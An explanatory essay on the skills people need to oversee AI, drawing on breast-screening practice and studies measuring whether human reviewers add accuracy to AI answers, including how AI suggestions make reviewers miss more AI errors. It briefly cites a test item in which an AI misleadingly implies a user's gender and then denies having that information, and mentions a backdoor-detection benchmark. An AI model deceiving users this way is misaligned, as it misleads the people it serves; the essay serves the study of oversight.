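# Which human skills overseeing AI requires when human-AI teams outperform humans alone

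## What a person who oversees an AI is asked to do

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer or reviewer checks an AI system's output for errors and corrects them. Breast screening is a good example because people and software already read the same X-ray images there.

At some German screening sites, a radiologist checks a woman's mammogram, four images that show each breast from two angles, for signs of cancer. If the radiologist classes the examination as unsuspicious but the AI has rated the same images highly suspicious, an alert then appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes this "safety net" in software from the German company Vara. Other products attach a score,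 as in a sample image in *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, where a tumour is outlined beside the computer's rating of how suspicious it is.

By this point the radiologist has read the images unaided and, when the AI's result differed, judged whether it had detected something real. Oversight can also mean choosing between two answers that others have given, or taking over when the AI is unavailable. A person may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

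### Four jobs and the skills they call for

Reading mammograms unaided is mostly searching. Readers in England find cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women they screen, so they look through more than a hundred normal examinations for each cancer they find, with no marks on the images to show them where to look.

A reviewer can catch an AI's false alarms more easily than its misses. With a false alarm, the reviewer only has to decide whether the marked spot is a cancer. Experience with the system helps, since someone who has seen it flag harmless scars will treat the next flagged scar with some suspicion. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which a separate panel of two or three senior readers did this job. They reviewed the cases of women whom the human readers had cleared but the AI had not, and they could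 see the regions the AI had marked. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check, so the reviewer has to search the whole image, much as they would without the AI.

People who work in breast screening had to choose between two answers before AI was introduced. In double reading, two readers judge the same mammogram, usually independently. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, makes double reading mandatory in England. If the readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates by reviewing the mammogram and deciding whether to recall the woman for tests. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers wanted to recall, to reduce unnecessary recalls. In Germany, a single suspicious reading is enough to convene a consensus conference between the two original readers and a head radiologist. An AI can replace one of the two readers, and the arbitrators then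 weigh a colleague's opinion against the AI's output. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) set up this arrangement with past mammograms from two London centres and had pairs of readers arbitrate.

Two measures describe readers' accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom they do not recall. If readers screen 1,000 women, 12 of whom have cancer, and recall 9 of the 12 along with 30 healthy women, their sensitivity is 75% (9 of 12) and their specificity is 97% (958 of 988). Recalling more women usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

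The *Breast screening* guidance on image reading points out that an arbitrator can raise specificity but not sensitivity. A cancer that both readers missed does not normally reach arbitration. The guidance asks for "highly discriminative skills" in this role and attributes them to experience and to feedback from the assessment clinic, where doctors examine the women whom the readers recalled. It also requires arbitrators to keep reading at least 5,000 cases a year, the same minimum as for any other reader. This rule seems to be based on the view that choosing between readers' judgments depends on skill at reading.

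The 3 cancers that the readers missed in the example would mostly come to light as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. In England, the next round comes three years later. Companion NHS guidance on these cancers, also titled *Breast screening*, puts them at about 3 per 1,000 women screened. Around 80% had not been visible on the earlier image, and another 13% had shown changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them. Most readers would have caught the remaining 7%, which is roughly one cancer per 5,000 women screened, or about one a year for a reader who handles the NHS minimum number of cases. A reader therefore seldom learns of a plain miss, and may learn of it years late. This makes it slow to learn from experience alone, whether the miss was the reader's own or an AI's.

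The last job is taking over when the software is down or cannot handle a case. The AI system that Warren and colleagues studied could not process examinations of women with breast implants, or examinations with more or fewer than four images, so two people would still have to read those. Whoever takes over needs all the skill required to do the work without AI, perhaps after a long stretch with little practice.

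What people are asked to do depends on how a hospital uses the AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, groups the arrangements into three types. When the AI serves as an independent second reader, people have more disagreements to arbitrate. When it triages, deciding how many people (if any) will read each examination, they read only the examinations selected for them. When it only annotates the image, they judge its marks.

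*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. It lists three forms of oversight, each more demanding than the last. Handover means taking control when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Error detection means spotting a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means relying on the AI when it is right and intervening when it is wrong, to the point where the person and AI together outperform either alone. This order makes sense as a ranking of what the person and AI achieve together, but handover is probably the most demanding in terms of how much of the original skill a person has to keep.

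Some overseers don't need to be able to do the AI's task themselves. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts such as doctors and judges, who can assess a particular output, from people who are trained to detect AI failures but have no expertise in the task. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI that looks for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses, while a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the system's performance over time, which doesn't require reading scans. The hard question concerns people in the radiologist's position, who have to judge whether the AI is wrong about a particular patient.

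European law will soon require people who oversee high-risk AI to be competent, without defining competence. In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article specifies whether competence includes being able to do the task without the AI. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside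 regulated products.

### How a reviewer can gain from an AI and still make its results worse

In a hypothetical task with 100 yes-or-no cases, a person alone gets 70 right, the AI alone gets 80, and the person who can see the AI's answers gets 76. The AI is the better member of this team because it scores higher alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it human augmentation when a team does better than the human alone, and synergy when it also does better than the AI alone. This team shows augmentation, because it gets 76 cases right and the person alone gets 70. Other researchers call synergy "complementarity", which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats as a property that a team either has or lacks. A team has it if its error rate is lower than both the human's and the AI's.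 Here the team errs on 24 cases, the person on 30 and the AI on 20, so the team lacks complementarity.

The totals do not reveal where the reviewer went wrong. One breakdown that fits them looks like this:

| Who is right when working alone | Cases | Cases the team gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 |
| Only the person | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |

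Compared with the person working alone, the team gained 12 correct answers from the AI and lost 6 that the person would have got right. Compared with the AI alone, the reviewer corrected 4 errors but changed 8 correct answers to wrong ones. Both comparisons are sound and describe the same score of 76. A manager would see an improvement when comparing that score with results from before the AI arrived, but a loss when comparing it with what the reviewer would get by accepting every AI answer.

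The 6 lost answers are cases of over-reliance, where the reviewer accepted a wrong answer from the AI when their own would have been right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, count any acceptance of incorrect advice, which would add the 10 cases that neither got right, for a total of 16. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts only people who had the correct answer and gave it up. This narrower definition is more useful for thinking about skill, because in the 6 cases the reviewer had the ability and set it aside. In the other 10, being warier of the AI would not have helped, because the reviewer's own answer was the same wrong one. The opposite mistake, rejecting the AI when it is right, is under-reliance, and it accounts for the 8 spoiled answers.

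Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the stricter comparison because, if the team cannot beat its better member, one could use that member alone. They grant that augmentation is the sensible standard where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. Simple accuracy also weights all errors equally, but a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, so a team with a lower score might still be preferable. But the pattern in the example is common. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) find that, across hundreds of experiments, teams on average beat people alone but fall short of their better member.

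A reviewer who picked the right answer every time the two disagreed would reach 90, ten more than the AI.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) gave the first clear statement of the overseer's problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which concerns process plants and cockpits. Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hard ones, and the operator now gets less practice for them.

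Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand and has since only watched it may be a beginner again. That operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Operators' knowledge suffers too, because people best retrieve what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. The first people to monitor an automated plant could draw on years of manual work, but their successors would lack that experience. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

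Monitoring has a further problem, which led Bainbridge to write that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to approve one.

That argument goes too far for many AI systems. It would hold if the computer were better in every case, but the reviewer in the invented example, though worse than the AI overall, is right on 10 cases where the AI is wrong. Checking could therefore catch some errors, but the reviewer does not know which 10 cases those are. Parts of the argument also apply only to control rooms, since a radiologist examining a still image is not steering a plant and can look again. The point about practice still applies. Deskilling, the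 loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with AI, is now a medical concern in colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to spot growths in the bowel.

### Two strategies

One response is to keep people able to do the whole task unaided. They might work some cases without the AI, or commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as the radiologist does under the German safety net. Someone who keeps that ability can take over in an outage and might notice a cancer that the AI left unmarked. However, the organisation has to keep paying people to practise something the AI may do better. The ability is also not enough by itself. The reviewer in the example could do the task with 70% accuracy and still made the AI's results worse by 4 answers.

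The alternative is to give people only the kinds of case they still handle better than the AI, if someone could identify those in advance, and let their other skills fade. Bainbridge was doubtful about this too. Engineers in 1983 already had the "Fitts list", which gave human and machine the tasks each does best, but Bainbridge, following other writers, judged it no longer sufficient because it ignored how to maintain the operator's skill. A division of labour that suits today's reviewers could deprive the next generation of the practice they would need to do the same job. How serious that is depends largely on whether catching an AI's errors takes the same skill as doing the task. If it does, people who lose the task skill will also lose the ability to review. If the two skills are mostly separate, a hospital could train reviewers who never learn to read cases without the AI.

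These strategies can conflict under the NHS reading minimum of 5,000 cases a year. Replacing the second reader with an AI roughly halves the number of screening reads that people do. If a unit's readers are close to the minimum, the manager can either keep everyone and let each fall well short of it, or keep about half of them reading as many cases as they do now.

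## How to measure whether a reviewer adds anything to an AI

A reviewer can change a team's score only on cases where either the human or the AI, but not both, would have been right alone. The first step is therefore to sort cases into the same four groups as in the hypothetical task. The share of cases that both get right alone is b, the share that only the human gets right is h, and the share that only the AI (the machine) gets right is m. Both get the remaining cases wrong. The human alone scores b + h, and the AI alone scores b + m.

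If the team's final answer is always one of the two that its members would have given alone, the team gets every case in b right and every case in the last group wrong. In the remaining cases, exactly one of the two answers is right, and the selection rate, s, is how often the team picks it. The team's score is b + s(h + m). A perfect chooser has a selection rate of 100% and scores b + h + m.

To beat its better member, the team must score more than b plus the larger of h and m. Taking b from both sides and dividing by h + m gives a break-even rate:

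s > max(h, m) / (h + m)

In the hypothetical task, only the reviewer or only the AI was right in 30 cases. The AI was right in 20 of these, so always siding with it would be correct 67% of the time. The reviewer had to beat that to add anything, but picked correctly in 16 cases, or 53%.

Beating the person alone is easier, because s only has to exceed h / (h + m), which is 33% here. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that teams in many studies beat people alone mainly because the AI was more accurate than people, so a person could do better by always following it.

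The break-even rate can also be written as ½ + g/(2d), where g is the gap in accuracy between the person and the AI, and d is the share of cases on which exactly one of them is right. The rate is 50% when the two are equally accurate. It rises as the gap widens, and a given gap raises it more when d is small.

### Break-even rates with weak and strong AIs

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set so far of human and AI answers to the same safety-related questions. They took 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some ask whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message is deceptive, or which of two replies a user preferred, and others test reasoning or cultural knowledge. The 416 raters came from Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Three raters answered each question in each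 of three conditions, one without AI help and two with it, giving 35,613 judgements. The researchers counted the most common of the three answers as the human answer.

Without help, people scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8% of questions, only the people on 12.7% and only Sonnet on 15.5%. A reviewer who always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. On the 28.2% of questions where only one was right, the break-even rate is 15.5 / 28.2, or 55%, so a reviewer would have needed to choose only slightly better than chance to beat Sonnet.

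*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same research programme, found a larger gap between people and AI. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while raters from Prolific answered 49.9% correctly. On 8.9% of questions, the raters were right and the model was wrong. A perfect chooser would have scored 77.8%, about the same as in the later study, but the break-even rate was 76%.

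With a much better AI, the rate climbs steeply. In an invented case, the AI is right 95% of the time, people still score 62.5% overall, and they are right on about 37% of the AI's errors, as they were with Sonnet's. Here are the four cases side by side, in percent:

| | Hypothetical task | Shi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Invented 95% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (b) | 60 | 49.8 | 41.0 | 60.7 |
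| Only the human right (h) | 10 | 12.7 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Only the AI right (m) | 20 | 15.5 | 27.9 | 34.3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 3.2 |
| AI alone | 80 | 65.3 | 68.9 | 95.0 |
| Human alone | 70 | 62.5 | 49.9 | 62.5 |
| Perfect chooser | 90 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 96.8 |
| Break-even selection rate | 67 | 55 | 76 | 95 |

The 95% accurate AI makes 50 errors per 1,000 cases. People alone would get about 18 of those cases right, but they would get 343 wrong that the AI gets right. A reviewer who corrected all 18 errors would beat the AI only if they changed fewer than 18 of those 343 correct answers to wrong ones. A reviewer who corrected 9 could make at most 8 such changes. Most of the reviewer's job is therefore knowing when not to intervene. To beat people working alone, however, the reviewer would only need to pick the right answer in just over 5% of disagreements.

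The 37% is a guess about an AI that nobody tested. Its remaining errors might be ones that people find easy. But even if people got all of them right, the break-even rate would still be 88%, because people would so often be wrong where the AI is right.

AIs this accurate are already common on some oversight tasks. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty benchmarks and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a benchmark because the model made few errors on it. On one test of finding backdoors hidden in computer code, the model scored 95.8%. The 55% break-even rate therefore applies to tasks they chose partly because AI was still bad at them.

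These figures give a missed cancer and a needless recall equal weight, so a breast-screening clinic would want one four-way table for women with cancer and another for healthy women.

### Discernment and leaning towards the AI

A selection rate does not show whether a reviewer can tell good AI answers from bad ones. A reviewer who sided with the AI in a random 60% of disagreements would adopt 60% of the AI's correct answers and keep 40% of their own correct ones. These two rates add up to 100%, as they do for any reviewer whose choices don't depend on who is right.

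Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used this sum to test discernment. In the data they analysed, people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then discussed the same questions with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Across 1,395 disagreements, the two rates added up to 147%, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

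The reviewer in the hypothetical task fails this test. They kept 4 of 10 correct answers of their own (40%) and adopted 12 of 20 from the AI (60%). These rates add up to 100%, which is what a coin weighted to pick the AI's answer 60% of the time would be expected to achieve.

A reviewer with real discernment can still make an accurate AI's results worse. A reviewer who makes the right choice 73.5% of the time whichever side is right, for a sum of 147%, would raise Sonnet's score on the questions from Shi and colleagues from 65.3% to about 70.5%. The same reviewer would lower the score of the invented 95% AI to about 87%. The reviewer can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence to override the AI as it improves. That means knowing roughly how often this AI is wrong on this kind of case, which is different from being skilled at the task.

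### Why people and AIs err on different cases

How much a reviewer could add depends on how often the reviewer and the AI get the same questions wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and people were both wrong on 22% of the questions. If their errors had been statistically independent, both would have been wrong on 13%. The extra overlap lowers h and m by 9 points each, so the perfect chooser scores 78% instead of 87%.

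Two AIs' errors overlap more than a person's and an AI's do. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical errors, Shi and colleagues measured 0.41 between people and AI models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Picking the correct answer whenever either model had it would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% when picking between people's answers and one model's. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall. A second AI is a cheaper checker than a person but more likely to miss what the first one missed.

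The theory behind this comes largely from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks identify the objects in the same set of distorted photographs. All six people who saw certain pictures named the object with high confidence, while at most one network got it right. On other pictures, the networks did better than the people. A person's judgements correlated with a network's at around 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

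Steyvers and colleagues then used a statistical model to combine answers in pairs, so their results show how much useful information the answers contained. A human reviewer might extract less. They required a person paired with a network to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different standard from beating the better member of the pair. Mixed pairs met it only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the network fell within what the researchers call a "relatively narrow band". The band would have been wider if human and machine judgements had been uncorrelated, but it would still have had limits, because a sufficiently weak partner adds little even when it makes different mistakes.

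Confidence ratings helped the model weigh the person's answer against the network's. On the most distorted pictures, the combination was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the two answers. Adding the person's rating of low, medium or high confidence, which takes almost no effort to collect, raised this to 68.6%. Adding the network's scores as well, and correcting for the kinds of object that the person and the network each tended to confuse, raised it to 74.8%.

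Errors may not differ this much on other tasks. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated, quite strongly in one of its two data sources. Prompting the models to argue against the human view or to use different information made the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts.

### What people stop catching when they see the AI's suggestions

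So far the human answers came from people working without AI, but reviewers usually see some of the AI's output. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. In the first, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument, without marking which was its top choice. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in and left the rest to the rater.

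Overall accuracy barely moved. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the split questions. Accuracy on AI errors, meaning how often people were right where the AI was wrong, fell sharply:

| | List of answers (Sonnet) | Split questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AI errors, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy on AI errors, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
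| Change where the AI is right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

The AI was right on nearly two-thirds of the questions, so a modest gain on those offset a large loss on the questions it got wrong. With the list of answers, people and Sonnet also gave answers that were more alike, and always choosing the better of the two would have scored only about 72%, down from 78%.

When a robot's detailed plan was unsafe, people's accuracy in judging whether the robot should carry it out fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and to 84.9% with the split questions. Their accuracy rose on safe plans.

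One question about deception shows how a list of answers can mislead. A user asks an AI which statement about eating disorders fits their demographic group, and the AI picks one that presumes the user is male. The AI is then asked about the user's gender and says it has no information on it. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included that answer, but also the argument that the AI had truthfully said what it did not know. Two of the three raters who saw the list chose the wrong answer. This was common. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about preferred replies.

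The split questions were supposed to direct raters' effort to the parts where Gemini was unsure. On the cultural questions, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in most sessions, so raters checked its work instead of supplying what it lacked.

It is less certain that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate rounds and cannot show that they assigned people at random. They tried each form of help with only one model, so nobody can separate the effect of the format from that of the model. On factual questions, the models whose accuracy the researchers measured could search the web but the assistants could not, which probably explains some of the 26-point drop on those questions when raters had the list of answers. The raters were crowd workers, and radiologists reading mammograms might be better at keeping to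 their own judgement. Still, the drop is large, and it appears with both forms of help.

A randomised experiment supports the same conclusion. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed data from 1,621 people who judged the tone of book or beer reviews or answered law-school logic questions, either alone or with an AI's answer on screen. On all three tasks, people with the AI scored higher on average than either people alone or the AI alone. Their advantage over the better of the two was 21% to 38% of what they would have gained by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. But on all 23 questions the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without it. A team can therefore outperform both its members even when its people catch fewer errors than they would unaided.

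### Letting software choose

If people cannot reliably pick the right answer, a program might be able to do it for them. Shi and colleagues collected human and AI answers separately and tested rules for choosing between them, mostly based on how confident each side was. They ran 260 configurations, each a combination of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method, and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the rule that turned out best for each configuration, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

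One simple rule had a small success that the average doesn't show. It compared the agreement among the three raters with the agreement among five answers from the AI, and chose the answer with more agreement. Over all the test questions, this raised Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 67.9%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 79.1%. By the break-even arithmetic, the rule chose correctly in about 58% of disagreements, above the 54.5% it needed.

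Confidence is a weak guide because the AI is often confidently wrong. When one of Sonnet's right answers was paired with one of its wrong answers, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini was 68%, and guessing would give 50%. On 39 questions about unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule kept it even though people had the right one. The researchers also read confidence from the internal workings of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, but no method consistently beat the better source there either.

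Knowing an AI's habits can work much better. On the cultural questions, raters marked each of four statements true or false, and usually exactly one was true. Sonnet sometimes marked several as true. When it did and only one side got the question right, the people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet marked just one statement as true, it was right 133 times and the people 20 times. Someone who knew this could have sided with the people in the first case and Sonnet in the second, and been right in 229 of 272 disagreements, or 84%, without knowing anything about the cultures. That figure is inflated, because the researchers found the pattern in the same data and it exploits a quirk of the test.

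Such patterns also transfer poorly. Shi and colleagues wrote routing instructions based on where people had beaten the AI in the study by Xu and colleagues, then had a language model apply them to the new questions. This did about a point worse than using the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. An organisation would probably have to learn how its own AI behaves on its own cases, and do so again when the AI changes.

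### What an organisation should record

The selection rate assumes that the team chooses between two existing answers. But a person and an AI can also reach an answer in conversation that neither had at the start. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people working with a language model improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. A more general test is whether the team corrects more errors in the AI's answers than it introduces. If it does, it beats the AI, wherever the final answers came from.

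An organisation can run this test by measuring a reviewer's accuracy separately on cases the AI gets wrong and cases it gets right. It needs both measures because, on a yes-or-no task, a reviewer who always contradicted the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Out of every 100 questions, raters with Sonnet's list of answers were right on about 7 that Sonnet got wrong and wrong on nearly 11 that it got right, so they finished almost 4 points behind Sonnet.

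The third number is the selection rate, and calculating it requires recording the reviewer's own answer before the AI's appears. Shi and colleagues could not calculate it for their assisted raters because nobody answered the same question both with and without help. For each case, it is enough to record the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and, once known, the truth. Recording the reviewer's confidence as well would allow a test of whether reviewers know when they are likely to be wrong.

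Researchers often split the selection rate into two. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) divides reliance into relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong. The second is how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. These are the two rates in the test of discernment. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports them alongside accuracy over all initial disagreements. On yes-or-no questions, this accuracy equals the selection rate. With more than two possible answers, it is lower because it also counts disagreements in which both sides are wrong.

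Mistakes in handling the data can reverse the result. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues first included older ratings that gave the unassisted group about seven votes per question, compared with about three for the assisted groups. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unassisted people looked better than they were. On another dataset, the researchers' software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers to the split questions. The researchers found and fixed both problems. A hospital could make the first mistake by comparing one radiologist who uses AI with two who don't.

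Having too few AI errors to test a reviewer on is a harder problem to fix. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, the AI got only 7 of the law-school questions wrong, and the team's lead over its better member was no longer reliable once they allowed for chance in which questions the test included. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes about 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If a reviewer is right on 37% of those errors, the reviewer's true rate could plausibly be between 24% and 50%. To measure the reviewer with any precision, an organisation needs several thousand cases with known outcomes, or a test set that deliberately includes many of the AI's past errors.

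## When human-AI teams beat their better member and when they fall short

Few single experiments contain enough AI errors to show whether people add anything, so in 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, with experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 on tasks such as spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients. Every experiment had to report how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed.

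Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted all 370 results to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores (how widely they vary), with a small correction for small samples. If people working alone average 70% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.64 means the team averages about 76%. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

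Teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of their better member by 0.23. The second comparison came out very differently in different kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Results | Team against better member (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
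| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

How a team compared with its better member depended most on whether the human or the AI did better alone. The AI was the better member in two-thirds of the results, so the overall loss partly reflects the mix of experiments. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team still beat its better member in 140 of 315 results, or 44%.

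In decision tasks, people choose from a set of options or give a number, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Compared with their better member, teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but there were few creation tasks and the average gain on them could be zero. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) went further and listed summarising social media posts among the tasks where teams were often better than either member. But in one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people who summarised posts themselves scored 5.8 out of 7, higher than people who edited the AI's drafts (5.5) or the AI alone (4.7).

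Explanations and confidence scores made no reliable difference. Neither did expertise, because teams with experts and teams with non-experts both came out at −0.23.

### The same result with language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The agents found 420 papers with 1,955 results, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better member by 0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

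In the earlier collection, teams' performance relative to their better member improved from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. The newer figures do not continue that trend, but they rest on few experiments, since only 54 of the 451 tested the AI alone.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, compared human-AI teams with both clinicians working without the AI and the AI alone. In each team, a clinician and a customised version of GPT assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians using their usual resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. Teams scored 82% when the AI gave its opinion after the clinician and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The teams clearly outperformed clinicians without the AI but showed no sign of outperforming the AI alone. The differences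 between the teams and the AI alone were not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that the clinicians made the AI's results worse.

### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one study to explain why it matters whether the human or the AI is better alone. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had crowd workers pick out fake hotel reviews, identify birds or classify satellite images in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each worker judged 30 cases. The researchers told workers who had an AI that it was 90% accurate, but drew 10 of the 30 cases from groups on which it did much worse. Its actual accuracy was 73% on both the reviews and the birds.

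| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. People could tell when to overrule the AI when classifying images of birds, but not when spotting fake hotel reviews, where they scored barely above the 50% they would get by guessing.

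A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's and that the team always settled on one of the two answers. When only one answer was right, people chose it about 60% of the time on the reviews and 86% on the birds. To beat the better member, they needed to choose it 69% of the time on the reviews and 61% on the birds. The required rate was only slightly higher for the reviews, so most of the difference came from how well people chose. If they had chosen as well on the reviews as on the birds, the team would have reached about 81% accuracy.

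However, this comparison is between two tasks, with crowd workers drawn from the same pool. It shows that people choose better on a task that people find easier, but not that a more skilled person chooses better than a less skilled one on the same task, which a hospital would want to know when hiring reviewers. The tasks also differ in what people can check. A bird's markings are visible in the photograph, but the text of a fake review may contain no sign that it is fake.

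Some participants also saw a note on how accurate the AI was on that type of case. Cabrera and colleagues found that the value of these notes depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and whether people could correct them. Recognizing an error and correcting it are separate abilities. Anyone who knows the AI is wrong on a yes-or-no question, like the reviews, also knows the right answer, but someone identifying a bird still has to pick the right species from many.

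### Are people who are good at a task better judges of the AI?

The pattern in the meta-analysis has a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. If people mostly stick to their own answers, the team's score starts close to the person's score. Any improvement from the AI's input then puts the team ahead of both members when the person is better than the AI. When the AI is better, the improvement has to exceed the whole gap between them before the team can beat the AI.

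In the hypothetical task from earlier, the person and the AI were both right on 60 cases, only the person was right on 10, and only the AI was right on 20. Suppose that when only one of them is right, the reviewer keeps 90% of their own correct answers and adopts 40% of the AI's. The team scores 60 + 9 + 8 = 77, which is 3 below the AI alone. If the two members' scores were swapped, so that the person got 80 alone and the AI got 70, a reviewer with the same habits would bring the team to 60 + 18 + 4 = 82, which is 2 above the person alone. The team would then beat its better member, even though the reviewer is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

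The pooled results fit this account. People gained from working with the AI in both groups of experiments, by 0.74 when the AI was better alone and by 0.40 when the people were. The larger gain was still not enough to match the stronger AIs working alone. The gain among people who were better than their AI shows some discernment, because siding at random with a weaker partner would have lowered their scores, but it doesn't show that they had more discernment than others.

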